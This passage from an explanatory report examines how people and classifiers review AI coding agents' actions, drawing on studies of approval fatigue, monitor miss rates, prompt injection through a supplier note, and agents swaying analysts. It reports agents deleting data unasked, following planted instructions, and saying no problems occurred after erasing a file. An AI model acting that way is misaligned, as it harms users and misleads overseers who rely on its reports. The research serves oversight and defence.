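Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

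This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it is weaker evidence about approvers. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 6 in every 10,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 6. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones per 10,000, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

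A person did not necessarily approve the harmful actions in the manual sessions. In manual mode, a user's rule allowing Python commands stays in effect, so a destructive script could run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores such broad rules. Some of the difference between the modes may therefore come from actions that nobody was asked to approve, and a more attentive approver would not have prevented that harm.

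### What approvers say about themselves

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these measurements suggest. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, and nearly half said they read requests carefully. If the same share of Anthropic's testers had read requests carefully and recognised a clearly dangerous command, they would have caught at least three times as many of these commands as they did. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to make the self-reports doubtful.

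People can also truthfully tell a survey that they review their agent's work and still miss defects in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success varied widely.

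The practitioners gave several reasons for paying less attention. One told Salerno and colleagues that he stopped caring once the requests had become familiar, and 31.8% of the survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely after it has proved reliable. Others blamed deadlines. A practitioner with three hours to deliver something said he would not read anything and would test the result afterwards. He deals with a shortage of time by not reading, whereas the person Stone describes tries to keep up with everything.

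Another practitioner became more careful after reading horror stories about agents, which changed what he expected an agent to do while his workload stayed the same. This is one anecdote, but it fits the automation experiments in which people monitored better after seeing a failure.

Approvers' decisions also follow patterns that random lapses would not produce. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which of their data it could use in different situations. Participants' choices depended on the situation and the kind of data, and were fairly consistent across similar situations. A model trained on these choices predicted others with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier choices.

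Even so, people in this study often granted too much access or too little. They were answering questions about imagined situations, with no agent interrupting their work, so people can grant poor permissions even when they aren't busy. But the study measured preferences about sharing data, and choosing unwisely what to share is a different problem from failing to notice a dangerous command.

But predicting what approvers will do would not necessarily protect them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since users may approve only because they are tired or facing a deadline.

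### Where automated review does badly

Fatigue and distraction don't affect automated review, so its mistakes help show what attention alone can't fix. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast check that leans towards blocking and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reasons about the flagged actions, which reduces the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 real actions.

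The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't bias it toward approval. A human approver sees the explanations and may defer to them.

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history.

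Automated review did much worse on AmPermBench, a benchmark described in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its 128 tasks, the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and automated review let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

Part of the problem was that more than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. An agent can often do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Because it blocked harmful and harmless actions at almost the same rate, its sensitivity on these tasks was about zero.

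This doesn't contradict the 89% in the tester study, where the commands were clearly dangerous. But it limits what that comparison shows, because automated review has the greatest advantage over an approver who isn't reading when the danger is obvious. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in April. In trials with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though AmPermBench's tasks are ambiguous rather than malicious.

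Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On ambiguous tasks, users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. Ji and colleagues compared the classifier with a reference answer, not with people, so the size of that advantage is still unknown.

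## Failures that full attention would not prevent

An approver who closes her email and reads every prompt may still miss harmful requests, just as automated review did on ambiguous tasks. To refuse a harmful request, she needs the relevant facts on the screen, and she has to look at them, work out what they mean and overrule the agent. Suppose that prompts contain the relevant facts for 60% of harmful requests, that she reads half of all prompts, that she recognises the harm in 80% of the cases where she could, and that she then overrules the agent 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give a catch rate of

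0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 22%

If she read every prompt, the 0.5 would become 1 and the catch rate would double to 43%, but most harmful requests would still get through.

### Prompts that leave out the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of its 290 reports partly to the way users review an agent's actions. In 80 of them, the user had told the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the action would do to the user's files. Six reports had both problems.

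The study has no category for people who approved a clear prompt without reading it. Such cases surely exist, but they would be hard to find in this material. Most of the reports are complaints that developers posted on GitHub, where people are more likely to blame the product than to admit that they clicked without looking. The study therefore can't show whether poor prompts do more damage than careless approvers. It does show that some damage follows prompts that even a close reader could not have understood.

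With `python3 setup.py`, the prompt doesn't show what the script will do, but a careful approver could open the file and check. With `cargo build`, the study's other example, she would have to check many more files. Cargo builds programs written in the language Rust, which usually rely on packages by other people, and a package can include a script that runs automatically during the build. A malicious package's script can read the key the developer uses to log in to other machines, and can change the settings that load whenever she opens a terminal. To rule this out, she would have to read every package's build script, and reread it whenever the package changed. In the earlier example, no request was worth more than 30 seconds of reading, so a sensible approver would not attempt this.

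Asking the agent for an explanation may not help, because it often has no more information than the person approving its actions. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where its reaction was known.

Sometimes the prompt does contain the relevant facts, but the user lacks the knowledge to understand them. One agent deleted a user's whole home folder instead of a file named `~`, because an unquoted `~` refers to that folder in the shell. An expert would probably spot the danger at once, but a beginner could study the command for a minute and still think it would delete only one oddly named file.

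### Harm spread over several steps

In other cases the request is what it appears to be, and the harm comes from what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Even if she remembered her restriction and read every word of the approval prompt, she could not tell from the screen that the attachment contains the raw rows.

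Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Two thirds of the harmful requests in their experiment were cumulative.

Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software separate from the agent records what the agent actually did, ignoring the agent's own account, and keeps track of what went into each file. When the agent writes a new file, the new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it:

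*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ …

where *L* is the set of sources behind a file. So report.csv inherits the raw invoice rows. A file that held only the totals would inherit them too, since the agent has to add up the rows to get the totals. Ancestry alone therefore can't separate the forbidden file from the permitted one, and the software also has to check how the agent derived the file against the user's restriction. If the record is incomplete, it reports the result as unknown.

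The screen shows the restriction in the user's own words, the exact transfer the agent has proposed and the history of the file. One statement just above the buttons combines these facts: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, but she has to judge for herself whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

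The ledger was the best of the four screens the volunteers used. Most of its improvement over the barest screen came from added information, and showing the exact details of the action alone lowered harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%. However, the first two screens also left out the user's restriction. A real user would at least partly remember it, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much seeing it would help.

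The ledger lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, which contained the same facts. This estimate adjusts for differences between requests, but its plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8 points. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software without any people, on a different set of requests.

| Harmful requests caught | People with the log | People with the ledger | Monitoring software alone |
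|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local | 30 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 51 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 69 of 80 |

The numbers are small, but cumulative harm was harder to catch in all three columns, including the one that involved no human attention. When Hossain and colleagues removed the software's memory of earlier steps, so that it judged each request more or less by itself, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. A person who remembered what she had already approved would do better, but if she had forgotten, full attention to the current prompt could not replace the missing history.

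When the violation depended on a chain of steps, the people with the ledger let through 7 of 30 harmful requests, the same number as the people with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much. These volunteers had the facts and the time to read them, so they probably missed the remaining violations because the reasoning was difficult.

They also had little idea when they were wrong. Each person rated their confidence in their decisions, and these ratings were more accurate on the richer screens, mostly because people were right more often. On every screen, the ratings predicted errors only slightly better than assuming the average error rate for every decision. An approver therefore can't rely on her own doubt to identify which requests need a second look.

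Letting the software block actions did more than showing its findings to people. In 120 runs with planted attacks, the block reduced the number of runs in which one agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6, and for a second agent from 58 to 7. With the block, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small models. The software also needs a complete record of what happened, and it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations when part of the record was missing.

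A consequence statement also gives the approver something new to trust. If she accepts a false one, the screen has caused the automation bias it was meant to prevent. Hossain and colleagues propose testing for this bias by showing people deliberately false statements. An agent, or an attacker who controls it, can also shape a request to win approval.

### Reading, thinking and following the agent

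An approver may have all the facts, think about them and still agree with the agent because the agent argued its case first. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended extending or ending the service.

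The analysts had to make four decisions along the way, and both options were defensible each time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating costs
- compare how productive farms were, after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much they changed over time
- assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
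- give more weight to farms that produce more, or count every farm equally

A coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour, and a second flip decided which option the final recommendation would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

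The analysts followed the agent's leaning on 86% of the four decisions, where chance would give 50%. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other. The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be chance. But its leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. As with the invoices, the outcome depended on a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

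When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately, which is some evidence against inattention, since inattentive people would presumably have remembered fewer.

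KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, gives figures that help separate passivity from persuasion. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Suppose they followed the agent in every one of those. To reach 86% overall, they must also have followed it in at least 77% of the decisions where they did engage:

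(0.86 − 0.39) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.77

Passivity alone therefore can't explain the result. But the calculation may make the analysts look more active than they were, because "taking a position" could mean agreeing with what the agent had just proposed. The agent usually spoke first, when many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

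Neither option was wrong, so the 86% is not an error rate. The trial can't distinguish analysts who were convinced by an honest argument, which is not careless, from those who went along to save effort. Following the agent may even have been wise. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

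The trial was also small and used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Agents have leanings even when they aren't told to take sides, so giving the agent such instructions is less unrealistic than it might seem. Without them, Claude Code chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

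Expertise may offer more protection when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, perhaps because there was no mistake for expertise to reveal.

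Approving a command differs from both tasks, since the approver only says yes or no and usually decides in seconds. But many requests include the agent's reasons for the action, and an approver with no view of her own may adopt them. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's opinion before offering their own. If people disagreed with the agent more often after stating their own view first, that would suggest the order of the arguments was a cause, because workload and attention would be unchanged. Users reject many of Claude Code's plans, so they don't always follow an agent, and they may resist most when they already know what they want.

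### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Most products ask the user to approve one command at a time, but the file-damage study proposes asking about changes to files instead. It introduces YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the user's files. The agent can run `cargo build` without asking, but YoloFS holds back every change to the files. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of what the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. If a script has added a stranger's key to the file that controls who can log in to the user's machine, the list shows that change, whatever the command was called.

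Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops the agent when it tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user whether to allow it. In the `cargo build` example, the user would have to decide whether a build may read her login key. Many developers who would approve the build without thinking would find that request alarming.

YoloFS also shows agents what each command did and lets them return to an earlier state. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other three, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

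The eight corrections suggest that the command had hidden the problem, because the agent found it once it was shown the effects. The three remaining cases are harder to interpret. A user might recognise at once that she never wanted those changes, or she might, like the agent, think they were part of the job. She could also miss the harmful change through ordinary inattention if she has to review two hundred changed files at the end of the day. YoloFS can only hold back changes to files, so it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

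### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 by comparing people who set rules for a simulated assistant with people who judged every action and people who had automated review first. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and looking at private information. The assistant asked the rule-setters only about actions covered by an "ask" rule, and actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

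| | Judged every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Writing the rules lowered the share of unrequested actions that people blocked by 20.1 percentage points, after adjustment, compared with judging every action. The 14.5-point gap between the people who wrote rules and the group with automated review was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either, though they might over many days, because people need to set them only once.

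Yan added 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment ended, which could have distorted their comparison with the group that judged everything. But the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among only the people assigned at random.

The 35 rule-writers faced 245 unrequested actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules permitted 15, and the other 199 went to them for approval. They approved 133 of these and refused 66, so 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had been approved by a person rather than permitted by a rule.

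Selection explains only a small part of the high approval rate. "Never" rules had already removed some of the actions people were most likely to refuse. But if the rule-writers had been as willing to approve as the people who judged every action, they would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions (40.3%). Even if all 99 had been among the 199 requests they received, their approval rate would have been 50%, well below the actual 67%. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already taken precautions, so the request seemed like a formality, but Yan didn't ask them for their reasons.

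This result counts against overload as the main cause, at least over a couple of minutes. The rule-writers answered about seven fewer requests than the people who judged everything, yet they approved each of the seven unrequested actions at a higher rate. A lack of information is also an unlikely explanation, since every group saw the same plain-language descriptions. The attempt to settle decisions in advance failed because people mostly chose "ask", which put the decisions off.

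People had to set rules for broad categories of action, which partly excuses their choices. A "never" rule for spending money would have stopped the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass nobody had asked for. That excuse doesn't apply to private information, because the user had requested neither of the simulation's actions in that category. A "never" rule would have blocked both without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of their 46 requests. However, they didn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover, and some may have been happy for an assistant to read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

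Yan suggests that before people choose a rule, the software could show them which requests it would send back to them. Yan also suggests that the software could propose narrower rules based on their earlier answers, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. If narrower rules led people to choose "ask" less often, the broad categories were probably the obstacle. If people still chose "ask" and then approved the requests, they may want the assistant to do more than they told it to.
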